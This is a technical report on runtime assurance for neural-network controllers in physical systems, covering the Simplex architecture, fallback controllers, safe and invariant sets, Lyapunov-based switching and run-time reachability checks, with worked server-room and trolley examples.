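# Runtime assurance for learned controllers: fallback controllers, safety filters and local checks

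## Learned controllers, safe sets and the parts of a safety envelope

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a machine safe when nobody has proved that its controller is safe. A separate, simpler mechanism monitors the machine and the controller's commands. It passes on harmless commands and blocks, corrects or replaces dangerous ones. The controller can be a human pilot or complicated conventional software, and engineers have applied the method to fighter aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and cars. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) described runtime assurance as emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems. Part of its appeal comes from machine learning, because a neural network can control a machine very well, yet engineers can seldom prove that it will never issue a dangerous command.

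### Control loops and setpoints

A controller works in a closed loop with the equipment it controls, called the plant. Sensors measure the plant's state, such as temperatures, speeds or positions. The controller computes a command from these measurements, and actuators such as valves, motors and fans carry it out. The sensors then measure the result, which the controller uses to compute the next command. A household thermostat works in a closed loop with one measurement and one switch.

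A command can act on the equipment directly, by setting how far a valve opens or how fast a fan runs. It can also be a setpoint, a target value that a lower-level controller tries to reach. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chiller, the machine that cools the water circulating through a large building. Its setpoint is a chilled-water temperature, which the chiller's own controller works to reach. The paper's learned controller, tested at two sites, read 50 measurements every five minutes and issued 12 commands, some of them setpoints and some of them orders to turn equipment on or off.

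Limits on commands are easy to enforce by comparing two numbers, but limits on the commands' effects are harder. The temperature an hour after a setpoint change depends on the lower-level controller, the weather and the number of people in the building, and Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that a hard limit on future measurements would hold.

### Why a learned controller is hard to prove safe

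A safety proof for a neural network in a closed loop has to cover every possible starting state of the plant and every disturbance it might meet. Verification tools cannot follow infinitely many trajectories, so many tools compute, for each time step, a region guaranteed to contain every state the plant could have reached. This region is usually somewhat too large, and because each step starts from the previous step's region, the excess can accumulate until the region reaches an unsafe state that the plant would never enter. Splitting the problem into many smaller cases keeps the regions tight, but the number of cases can grow very quickly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the same trade-off, with highly precise methods scaling poorly.

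*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) compares six of these tools, including one it introduces, on 12 standard benchmark problems. The plants had between 2 and 12 state variables, and the controllers were small networks with at most a few hundred units per layer. The new tool did best, certifying six of the eight problems in which the safety or performance requirement holds. None of the six tools settled the other two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, although the docking problem has only four state variables. The proofs also cover only short periods. In the cruise-control benchmark, 50 steps amount to five seconds of driving.

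Apart from speed and scale, retraining makes verification difficult because a proof applies only to one network with one set of weights. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on the latest data, so a proof about one day's controller would not have applied to the next day's. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that a system that is still learning cannot be verified in advance, even if it happens to be safe, because nobody knows how it will behave.

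Runtime assurance avoids the need to verify the learned controller itself. The network proposes commands, and a different component determines whether they reach the plant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating "capability" from "authority". Engineers have to verify only the component with authority and whatever it relies on. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification does not get harder as the network grows more complex and does not have to be repeated when the network changes.

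The same tutorial also describes the drawbacks of runtime assurance. The extra machinery adds cost, parts that can fail, evidence for certifiers to examine and places for an attacker to get in. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job or where the main controller can be exhaustively verified.

### The parts of the envelope

A safety envelope consists of limits on states and commands, plus the mechanisms that enforce them. It usually has three main components.

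| Component | Function | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Runs the plant for performance, without a proof of safety | advanced, complex, primary, nominal, unverified or high-performance controller |
| Fallback controller | Takes over when the learned controller is no longer reliable | backup, safety, recovery, reversionary, verified or high-assurance controller |
| Decision module | Determines whether a learned command may reach the plant | monitor, watchdog, decision logic |

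Hobbs and colleagues treat the enforcing mechanism as a mathematical function that takes the plant's state x and the main controller's proposed command u_des, and returns the command u_act that the plant receives. The function has to keep the state within the safety limits and, as far as that permits, keep u_act close to u_des. If the design is sound, the guarantee holds for any u_des, so the plant would stay safe even if a random-number generator replaced the neural network and made the plant useless.

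The decision module detects that the plant is approaching a limit and then selects the output. Some designs split these jobs between a monitor and a separate piece of logic or optimisation program. Some fallback controllers, called recovery controllers, perform an emergency manoeuvre, such as pulling an aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground, and hand control back as soon as they can. Others, called reversionary controllers, finish the task themselves, usually less efficiently.

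Hobbs and colleagues say the idea has so many names because engineers in many fields reinvented it independently. Some of these names are used in conflicting ways. Their list gives "baseline controller" as a name for the main, unproved controller, whereas *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "verified baseline controller" for the fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reserves "safety filter" for components that correct commands by optimisation and contrasts it with switching to a fallback, while other authors use the term for both. The narrower sense, in which a safety filter changes a proposed command as little as possible, is more useful.

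### Allowed states and safe states

Each safety limit is a condition on the plant's state x and can be written as φ(x) ≥ 0, where φ is a function of the state. For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them in metres minus 30. The allowed set contains every state that satisfies all such conditions at this moment.

A system can be in an allowed state and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit anything. But it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and even braking at one g (the acceleration of gravity), it would need more than 330 feet to stop. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that appears to break no limit now can lead to a state from which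 disaster is unavoidable.

The safe set consists of the states in the allowed set from which some available control can keep the plant within its limits forever. The car, travelling at speed v with maximum deceleration a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so a state at distance d from the wall is safe exactly when v² ≤ 2ad. If the car is two feet from the wall and can brake at one g, its highest safe speed is a little under 8 miles per hour.

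Forward invariance makes such a set useful. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a plant that starts inside the set stays inside it at all later times. If the set also lies wholly within the allowed set, a plant that starts inside it never leaves the allowed set. Suppose the set consists of the states where some function h(x) is at least zero. By Nagumo's theorem (1942), under mild technical conditions, the set is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point where h = 0. Only the boundary needs checking, because a plant must cross it to leave the set.

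Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the plant and its controller, so the same car has a smaller safe set with a gentler braking program. A set is control invariant if at least one achievable controller makes it forward invariant. The viability kernel is the largest control invariant part of the allowed set, and therefore the largest possible safe set. Proofs for a particular controller usually establish a smaller one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe set" for what this report calls the allowed set, and "recoverable set" for the states from which the fallback can rescue the plant.

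### Safe sets written in advance and safe sets found by simulation

One way to specify a safe set is explicitly, with a formula worked out before the plant runs, such as v² ≤ 2ad. Checking a state then only requires evaluating the formula, which is fast. But such formulas are hard to find for plants with many variables, and those that engineers do find tend to exclude many safe states. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, the allowed states of a mass on a spring form a square in the plane of position and velocity, and the region proven safe is an ellipse inside that square.

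An implicit safe set relies on a known fallback manoeuvre instead. A state belongs to the set if the plant, starting there and following the manoeuvre, would never break a limit. A computer can check this by simulating the manoeuvre from the current state, so the set needs no formula. Because the simulation can't run for ever, the manoeuvre has to end in a small region that engineers already know to be forward invariant, such as a car at rest, an aircraft circling in clear air or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues call this region the backup set. In the spring example, using the ellipse as the backup set and simulating from states outside it gives a larger safe region than the ellipse alone.

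Simulation is also easier to adapt to change, since a new obstacle or a heavier load requires new inputs rather than a new proof. But the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the forecast, and small errors in the model or the measurements matter more the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

### A server room with a limit of 27 °C

A small invented example makes these ideas concrete enough to calculate with. A room full of computers must not get hotter than 27 °C. Its temperature T changes at a rate of

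dT/dt = 0.5 − 0.7u °C per minute,

where u is the cooling command, between 0 (off) and 1 (full). With the cooling off the room warms by 0.5 °C per minute, at full cooling it loses 0.2 °C per minute, and at u = 5/7, or about 71 per cent, the temperature holds steady. A learned controller sets u, and its commands act at once. The decision module checks it every 5 minutes, in which time a room without cooling would warm by 2.5 °C. If the decision module hands control to the fallback, the changeover leaves the room with no cooling for 4 minutes, after which the fallback runs the cooling at full power.

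The allowed set is every temperature up to 27 °C. If full cooling were always available at once, the safe set would be just as large, because a command of u = 1 would start to lower the temperature even at exactly 27 °C. But that command would have to come from the learned controller, which nobody has proved safe. Under the fallback, the room first warms by 4 × 0.5 = 2 °C, so the changeover must begin at 25 °C or below. A room at 26 °C is allowed, but the fallback would let it reach 28 °C. Unlike the car, this room could still be kept within its limit by immediate full cooling, but the fallback cannot provide that.

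Temperature alone does not fully describe this room once a changeover has begun, because 26 °C with one minute to go is harmless and 26 °C with four minutes to go is not. Let s be the number of minutes of changeover still to come, with s = 4 before it starts. The explicit safe set under the fallback is then

T + 0.5s ≤ 27.

During the changeover, T rises by 0.5 each minute while 0.5s falls by the same amount, so the left-hand side stays constant. Afterwards, s is zero and T falls. The set is therefore forward invariant under the fallback, and setting s = 4 recovers the 25 °C threshold.

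The implicit route gives the same number. A computer simulates four minutes without cooling from the current temperature and checks that the room ends at 27 °C or below. The simulation can stop there because the states in which the room is at or below 27 °C and the fallback is already running form a backup set. Simulating saves no work for one room, but it may be the only practical route for a plant with dozens of interacting temperatures and flows.

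### What should the guarantee rest on?

Researchers largely agree on the purpose of the safety envelope but disagree about which part of it should provide the proof of safety. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple, verifiable fallback. The architecture's guarantee comes from the fallback, which engineers have proved safe in advance. A second approach requires less proof beforehand. During operation, the computer runs simulations, of the kind that Kim and colleagues compare, to check that the fallback could still keep the plant safe after the next command. Control barrier functions and predictive filters correct each command by the smallest amount that keeps the plant in the safe set. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this requires fresh estimates of the state and a fallback for when the optimisation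 fails. For discrete decisions, Könighofer and colleagues survey shields, which are enforcers computed from rules in formal logic. A shield permits only actions after which the learner can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. Uncertainty gates block an action when the model's predictions of its effects are uncertain or conditions differ from the training data, but Könighofer and colleagues hold that uncertainty estimates alone cannot give a strict guarantee. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues cooled, as in Google's data centres, part of the protection came from the on-site control system, which checked every command from the learned controller before any equipment carried it out.

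## Switching to a fallback controller proved safe in advance

In the Simplex architecture, engineers prove in advance that a simple fallback controller can keep the plant within limits from any state in a certain region. The complicated controller operates without restriction inside that region, and the fallback takes over at the edge. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the architecture with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, and later described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

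### Upgrading software on a running plant

Simplex was originally meant to address the fear of upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better process. The process worked on a pilot plant and needed only new setpoints and a minor change of sequence, but the line manager refused to install it. He refused because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change that code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

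Critical systems of the time usually ran identical software on several computers and used the majority output. That protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, because every copy contains the same error. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the two old ones outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system uses the faulty output.

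Sha and colleagues' solution was analytic redundancy, in which two controllers can back each other up as long as both meet the same requirements, even if their outputs differ. An oxygen mask backs up a pressurised cabin in this way. They separated safety specifications, which rule out states that cause damage or injury, from performance specifications, such as how fast the plant responds and how closely it follows its setpoints. A new controller has to match the old one only on safety. The other computers therefore monitor the plant instead of comparing outputs, and they take control away from the new controller if the plant violates a safety specification.

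Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the method to plasma-enhanced vapour deposition, an industrial process used to make semiconductors.

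The scheme works the same way whatever makes the new controller untrustworthy, so it was easy to extend to neural networks, where each retraining amounts to a software upgrade. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper of that name, already lists neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that the high-performance side may use. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) treat their deep-learning controllers as untrustworthy by definition and build the architecture around them. Zheng and colleagues make a Simplex layer the runtime safeguard for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI systems.

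### Why the fallback should be simple

One might instead build several complicated controllers and hope that they fail at different times. Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that such diversity makes software robust. In the model that Foo reproduces, the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing is

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it and k is a constant. Suppose that one team with the whole budget would write a controller with a 90 per cent chance of completing its task. Three teams with a third of the budget each would write controllers with a 73 per cent chance (0.9³). A majority vote among the three succeeds 82 per cent of the time, so splitting the budget has made things worse.

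The formula does favour three voting versions if the single controller would be more than about 96 per cent reliable. But this calculation treats the versions' faults as independent, and Foo points out that engineers have no method for making them independent and no reliable way to measure the harm when they are not.

Cutting complexity is the safer choice. A fallback with a tenth of the complexity and a third of the budget would be 97 per cent reliable by the same formula, and engineers may be able to prove such a small program correct. It can be small because it has less to do. A University of Illinois lecture gives the example of power steering. The driver must be able to steer when the power fails, so the car keeps a mechanical linkage, and the power assistance only makes steering easier. According to Foo, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based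 on the older 747's.

### Designing the fallback and its ellipsoid

Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, outline the classical design method, which engineers have used for systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16 fighter. It starts from a linear model of the plant,

dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here x lists the state variables, measured as deviations from the setpoint, u lists the commands, and A and B are constant matrices. Few real plants are linear, so the model is usually an approximation that holds near the setpoint.

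The limits are also linear. Each limit on the state is an inequality aᵀx ≤ 1, and each limit on the actuators is an inequality bᵀu ≤ 1, where the vectors a and b determine which variables the limit concerns and how strict it is. Together, the state limits enclose a flat-faced region called the allowed set.

The fallback multiplies the measured state by a fixed matrix of gains, u = Kx. With this controller in charge, the plant obeys

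dx/dt = (A + BK)x.

To prove that this loop is safe, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the setpoint, positive everywhere else and always falling while the fallback runs. It behaves like the height of a marble rolling to rest in a bowl. For a linear plant a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx is enough, where P is a symmetric matrix chosen to make V positive away from the setpoint. Differentiating along the plant's motion gives

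dV/dt = xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x.

If the matrix in square brackets is negative definite, the expression is negative and V falls for every x except zero. The states with xᵀPx ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid around the setpoint. The plant could leave this ellipsoid only if V rose, so a plant that is inside it stays inside under the fallback.

The ellipsoid must also fit within the limits. The maximum of aᵀx over the ellipsoid is the square root of aᵀP⁻¹a, so a state limit holds throughout it if aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1. The fallback's commands stay within an actuator limit if bᵀKP⁻¹Kᵀb ≤ 1. Without this condition, the proof might assume a force that the motor cannot deliver.

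Many pairs of K and P meet these conditions, and engineers want the pair with the largest ellipsoid. A direct search is awkward because the unknowns K and P multiply each other. Writing Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ removes the difficulty:

- The stability condition becomes AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0, where ≺ 0 means negative definite.
- Each state limit becomes aᵀQa ≤ 1.
- Each actuator limit becomes the condition that the block matrix with rows (1, bᵀY) and (Yᵀb, Q) has no negative eigenvalue.

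These are linear matrix inequalities, conditions on the sign of a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns. The ellipsoid's volume grows with the determinant of Q. Maximising the logarithm of that determinant under such conditions is a convex problem, so any local optimum a solver finds is also a global optimum. The gain is then K = YQ⁻¹.

A trolley on a straight rail has only two state variables, position p and speed v. Suppose it must stay within 1 metre of the middle and below 1 metre per second, and its motor can accelerate it by at most 1 metre per second squared in either direction. Under the fallback u = −p − v, the function V = 1.5p² + pv + v² never increases, since dV/dt = −p² − v². The largest ellipse of this shape that fits within all the limits is V ≤ 0.83, which covers about 59 per cent of the allowed states. No controller could protect more than about 92 per cent,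 since a trolley moving fast towards a nearby end of its range cannot brake in time.

Weaker damping allows a larger ellipse. With u = −p − 0.1v, the trolley's safe region is almost circular and covers 78 per cent of the allowed states. But the trolley's swings back and forth then take 14 seconds to halve in size, compared with 1.4 seconds under the first fallback. Maximising only the size of the region can therefore produce a fallback that is safe but very slow to recover.

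*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing design methods for setting no deadline for recovery and for not making a large region a design goal. The complaint about size is hard to reconcile with Sha's method, which searched for the largest ellipsoid from the start. The complaint about deadlines is fair, since a falling V guarantees that the plant will return, but not by any particular time. The paper's method aims for both the largest possible invariant region and timely recovery.

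### When to switch

If the decision module could watch the plant continuously and switch instantly, it could wait until the state reached the surface of the ellipsoid. Real modules check at intervals, and the fallback may need time to take hold. The learned controller may therefore keep control for another interval only if nothing it could do in that time would carry the plant out of the ellipsoid before the fallback takes effect. Suppose engineers calculate that V can rise by at most δ during one interval and the changeover that follows. The switching rule is then to hand over as soon as

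xᵀPx > 1 − δ.

The threshold is fixed at design time, so the check takes very little computation. For a plant with 12 state variables, it requires about 150 multiplications and one comparison.

In the server room of the previous section, temperature is the only variable before a changeover, so the ellipsoid shrinks to an interval and only its upper end, the 27 °C limit, matters. With checks every 5 minutes, the learned controller could turn the cooling off just after one check and add 2.5 °C before the next, and the four-minute changeover would add another 2.0 °C. The module must therefore switch whenever it reads more than

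27 − 2.5 − 2.0 = 22.5 °C.

With checks every minute, the learned controller can add only 0.5 °C between checks, so the threshold rises to 24.5 °C. A learned controller could then save energy by holding the room at 24 °C, whereas with the slower checks the module would immediately switch to the fallback. Checking even more often would raise the threshold only slightly, because the changeover alone keeps it below 25 °C.

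A fixed threshold also doesn't depend on what the learned controller is doing. At 23 °C with 5-minute checks, the module switches even if the learned controller has already turned the cooling to full. The switch then makes the room warmer, because it interrupts the cooling for four minutes.

### What the proof assumes

The thresholds are only as reliable as the model used to calculate them. Suppose that new computers make the uncooled room warm by 0.8 °C per minute instead of 0.5 °C. A room that passes a check at 22.5 °C could then reach 29.7 °C before the fallback starts. It would keep warming even at full cooling, which removes only 0.7 °C per minute. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can design for a range of possible plants, which protects against errors within that range, but a breakdown can take the plant outside it. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha concede that a physical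 failure can change the plant's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design may not work, and they propose a more robust version for such cases.

The actuators must also be able to reach the limits assumed in the design. The matrix inequalities keep the fallback's commands within those limits, but a worn pump or a half-blocked pipe cannot reach them.

Safety depends on timing as well as on the control law. Abdi and colleagues stress that the fallback and the decision module must run in every control cycle, and that the original architecture protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the fallback, the plant has no protection. In the server room, a single missed check could let the temperature reach 29.5 °C. Abdi and colleagues reduce the risk by running the fallback first in each cycle and having it write its command to the actuators'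 buffer. The complex controller runs next. The decision module runs last, and replaces the stored command with the complex controller's only if that command is safe. If the complex controller or the decision module hangs, the safe command is already in the buffer. If the fallback fails to finish on time, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer. Other designs put the fallback on separate hardware.

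The decision module must also know the plant's state. Sha and colleagues assume the state is observable, meaning it can be worked out from the measurements, and Abdi and colleagues assume faults do not alter sensor readings. If the server room's thermometer reads 1 °C too low, the worst-case temperature becomes 28 °C.

The classical design also assumes that the limits are fixed. Shen and Wang (2025), in *Emergency-Brake Simplex*, consider limits that change suddenly while the plant runs, so that part of the old ellipsoid becomes forbidden. Designing a new fallback on the spot usually takes too long, so they keep the old gains and move the setpoint, which shifts and resizes the ellipsoid to fit the new limits. In their simulations, this was between 100 and 10,000 times faster than a redesign. With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, redesign never succeeded and moving the setpoint succeeded in 49 per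 cent of cases, which left the plant without a proven fallback in the other 51 per cent.

### Plants without a usable fallback

The main objection to Simplex is that many plants have no fallback controller with both a safety proof and a large enough safe set. Fici and Ducard (2026) note in *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* that Lyapunov methods often underestimate the region from which a controller can bring a plant back to its setpoint. The ellipsoids often used in these methods fit badly into a region with corners, and a linear model of a nonlinear plant is accurate only near the setpoint. Methods that compute the plant's reachable states directly avoid the ellipsoids, but according to *Safe operation region estimation and certification*, they often rely on idealised models and work poorly when a plant has many variables.

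A small safe set is a practical problem even if the proof is correct, because the decision module will keep taking control from a learned controller that is operating safely. Sha did not expect this to happen often because, according to Foo's slides, a fallback designed purely for stability generally has a larger stable region than a high-performance controller and so does not restrict it. This is plausible when both controllers are conventional designs, but less so when the high-performance controller is a neural network trained on the full nonlinear plant, because the network may handle states far outside the region where a linear fallback has been proved safe.

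Defenders of the architecture can answer first that in many machines the fallback only has to stop the machine, not do its normal job. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes a laboratory where computer-controlled cars sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged their positions. Crenshaw's Simplex design reported the cars' positions correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and stopped a car when its position was too uncertain. Stopping is a poor fallback for an aircraft, though, and stopping a server room's cooling is itself dangerous.

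The other reply is that proofs no longer need a linear plant. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) built a verified fallback for nonlinear plants by abstraction, which replaces the continuous range of states with a finite model that a computer can search. For every state in its region, the fallback must have a command that keeps the plant within limits and brings it back into the region after one control cycle. The same command must also work if the computer crashes and restarts while the actuators hold their last setting. Jagtap and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a helicopter with three degrees of freedom, injecting faults into the software of both.

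This answers the objection for small plants, but the search grows quickly with the number of variables. If the method divides each variable's range into ten parts, a plant with six variables has a million cells and one with 50 variables has 10⁵⁰. Jagtap and colleagues also acknowledge that a longer restart shrinks the fallback's region, and that for some systems the region may be empty. In the server room, for example, with 5-minute checks and a half-hour changeover, the module would have to switch at 9.5 °C, far colder than anyone would run the room.

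Where no good equations exist, engineers can keep the architecture and give up part of the proof. Foo's slides suggest finding the recovery region by experiment in chemical plants, which often lack a precise model. Nesti and colleagues used a Lyapunov ellipsoid for a pendulum, but for a rover they set limits by hand, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles, because it is hard to write equations that cover every dangerous situation a rover might meet. Such limits can be sensible and well tested without guaranteeing that the fallback can rescue the rover from every state they permit. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) goes further and drops the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. The computer checks for safety while the plant runs.

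## Checking safety at run time instead of proving it in advance

A proof made in advance has to cover every state in the fallback's region, even though the plant may visit very few of them. A check at run time only has to cover the plant's present state, one proposed command and one way of recovering afterwards. If that recovery works, it doesn't matter that the fallback might fail from some other state.

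*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea in full. The fallback can be a neural network or an optimisation program, and only the decision module has to be correct.

### Black-Box Simplex step by step

The decision module always holds a stored plan, which is a list of commands whose last entry the plant can repeat for ever. Each control step then runs as follows:

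1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback builds a candidate plan that begins with this command and continues with recovery commands of its own.
3. The decision module simulates the candidate plan from the current state. It accepts the plan only if the plant stays in the allowed set throughout and would remain there if the last command were repeated for ever. An accepted plan replaces the stored one.
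4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

If the candidate passes, the plant receives the learned controller's command. If it fails, the plant receives the next recovery command from the last plan that passed. The learned controller can try again at the next step.

The safety proof is by induction over the steps. A plan is permanently safe if following it from the current state, and then repeating its last command, keeps the plant in the allowed set under any disturbances the model permits. If the stored plan is permanently safe, the module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan. After the plant carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. A plant that starts with a permanently safe plan therefore has one at every later step.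 The proof requires no assumptions about either controller, so a bad fallback reduces performance, because the module rejects more plans, but does not affect safety.

A module that rejected every plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about performance. They show that the learned controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a way to recover, the fallback always finds one, and the module accepts every plan that is permanently safe.

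### The server room with a run-time check

Suppose the server room is at 24 °C and the learned controller proposes u = 0.6. The room then warms by 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.08 °C per minute and reaches 24.4 °C after five minutes. If the changeover started then, four minutes without cooling would take the room to 26.4 °C, after which full cooling would bring the temperature down for good. The temperature never exceeds 27 °C under this plan, so the module accepts the command. The fixed threshold of 22.5 °C would have forced a switch.

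Five minutes later, at 24.4 °C, the same proposal leads to 24.8 °C and a peak of 26.8 °C, and passes again. At the next check, the proposal would lead to 25.2 °C and a peak of 27.2 °C, so the module rejects it and starts the changeover it approved five minutes earlier. The room peaks at 26.8 °C, as predicted.

In general, a command u passes if

T ≤ 22.5 + 3.5u.

With the cooling off, this is the old fixed threshold of 22.5 °C. The threshold rises as the learned controller proposes more cooling, so the controller could hold the room at 24.8 °C indefinitely by proposing u = 5/7. But the module must hold each approved command for the full five minutes. If the learned controller could change the command between checks, the module would have to allow for the cooling being turned off, and the threshold would fall back to 22.5 °C.

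### Simulated robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers solve an optimisation problem at each step, and the researchers stopped the solver early to make it produce unsafe plans. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten candidate plans, but all the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

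The module decides whether a plan ends safely by checking that the robots' final straight-line courses do not cross. This test is slightly too weak, because a robot could pass half a unit behind a slow one without crossing the course ahead of it, which would break the 1.7-unit limit. The simulated robots stayed far enough apart, but the induction is valid only if the test is right in every case.

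The second test used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter, with 16 state variables per aircraft. The main controller flew every aircraft straight towards the middle of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that has mostly been analysed with only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex disturbed the planned routes much less because it let the aircraft come as close as 1,600 feet, while the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. With 15 aircraft the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box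 Simplex kept a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet. It could stay that close to the required separation because the module predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them.

### Computing every state the plant could reach

One simulation is enough only if the model predicts exactly what will happen. If the starting state or the plant's behaviour is uncertain, the module has to account for every possible outcome. It does this by reachability analysis, which computes a slightly oversized region, as tools for verifying neural networks do. The excess can cause needless switches, but it cannot make the module miss a danger that the model includes.

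Suppose the uncooled server room warms at a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 °C per minute. Starting from 24 °C with u = 0.6, it will be between 23.9 and 24.9 °C after five minutes, and between 25.5 and 27.3 °C after a changeover. The module now rejects the command and would accept only a u of about 0.69 or more.

Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, combined such a calculation with a fallback region proved in advance. On an inverted pendulum, this more than doubled the region in which the complex controller could operate. A journal version with the same title (2016) showed that the calculation could run on small embedded processors. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) use a similar combination. Their fallback is proved only for a small region, but the plant may leave that region as long as, at some time within the forecast, every state it could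 reach under the fallback is back inside.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested real-time reachability on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Every 50 milliseconds, a safety module had 25 milliseconds to compute where the car could be during the next second if it held the proposed command. The first pass split the second into ten steps and enclosed the possible states in each step in a box. Each further pass halved the step length, which made the boxes tighter but took about twice as long. If any box touched an obstacle, a wall or another car's predicted path, the module switched to the fallback controller.

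Adding the module had mixed results. In simulation, a neural network steering from camera images at 1.5 metres per second among obstacles crashed in every run without the module. With it, the network had no crashes in one set of traffic conditions but still crashed in four out of five runs in another. A conventional controller that steers towards the widest gap had no crashes at 0.5 metres per second in one set of conditions without the module, but crashed in all ten runs with it.

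Musau and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee would require a verified fallback, and they had not verified theirs, a slower version of the gap-following controller. Unlike Black-Box Simplex, their module checked only whether the proposed command would cause a crash within a second, not whether the fallback could prevent one afterwards. In later experiments, a much longer forecast eliminated the crashes, but the module used the fallback far more often.

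### When the computation runs out of time

A late answer may be useless, so a run-time check needs a rule for what to do when time runs out. In Black-Box Simplex, an unfinished check counts as a rejection, and the module follows the stored plan, which it has already checked. If a controller gets stuck and proposes nothing, the module can substitute a default plan after a time limit.

Musau and colleagues instead use the answer from the last complete pass. The module estimates how long the next pass will take and stops if there is not enough time for it. The estimates were sometimes wrong, partly because the software ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a task will run. The module missed up to 2.8 per cent of its deadlines on average in simulation and up to 1.6 per cent on the car's own computer.

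In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) fix the number of passes in advance, based on the time left before the deadline, so that the calculation has a known worst-case duration. The shortest duration they could guarantee on an Infineon microprocessor was about 33 milliseconds.

Switching to the fallback first and calculating afterwards also avoids the deadline. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fallback verified in advance for a limited region. When the learned controller proposes a command that would leave the region, the fallback takes over, and the computer analyses the states the command would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback is safe from those states, it adds them to the region permanently, so the module will not intervene there again. If it cannot, it searches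 for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the known region. The verified fallback controls the plant during this analysis, and fewer proofs are needed as the region grows.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

Run-time checks can also replace verifying a learned safety proof in advance. A neural certificate is a neural network trained to serve as the function h that defines a forward invariant set, with h positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Training does not guarantee that h never falls below zero while the controller runs, so engineers normally verify this over the whole state space. That work multiplies with each added variable, as it does in the search by Jagtap and colleagues. Checking a single path takes far less computation.

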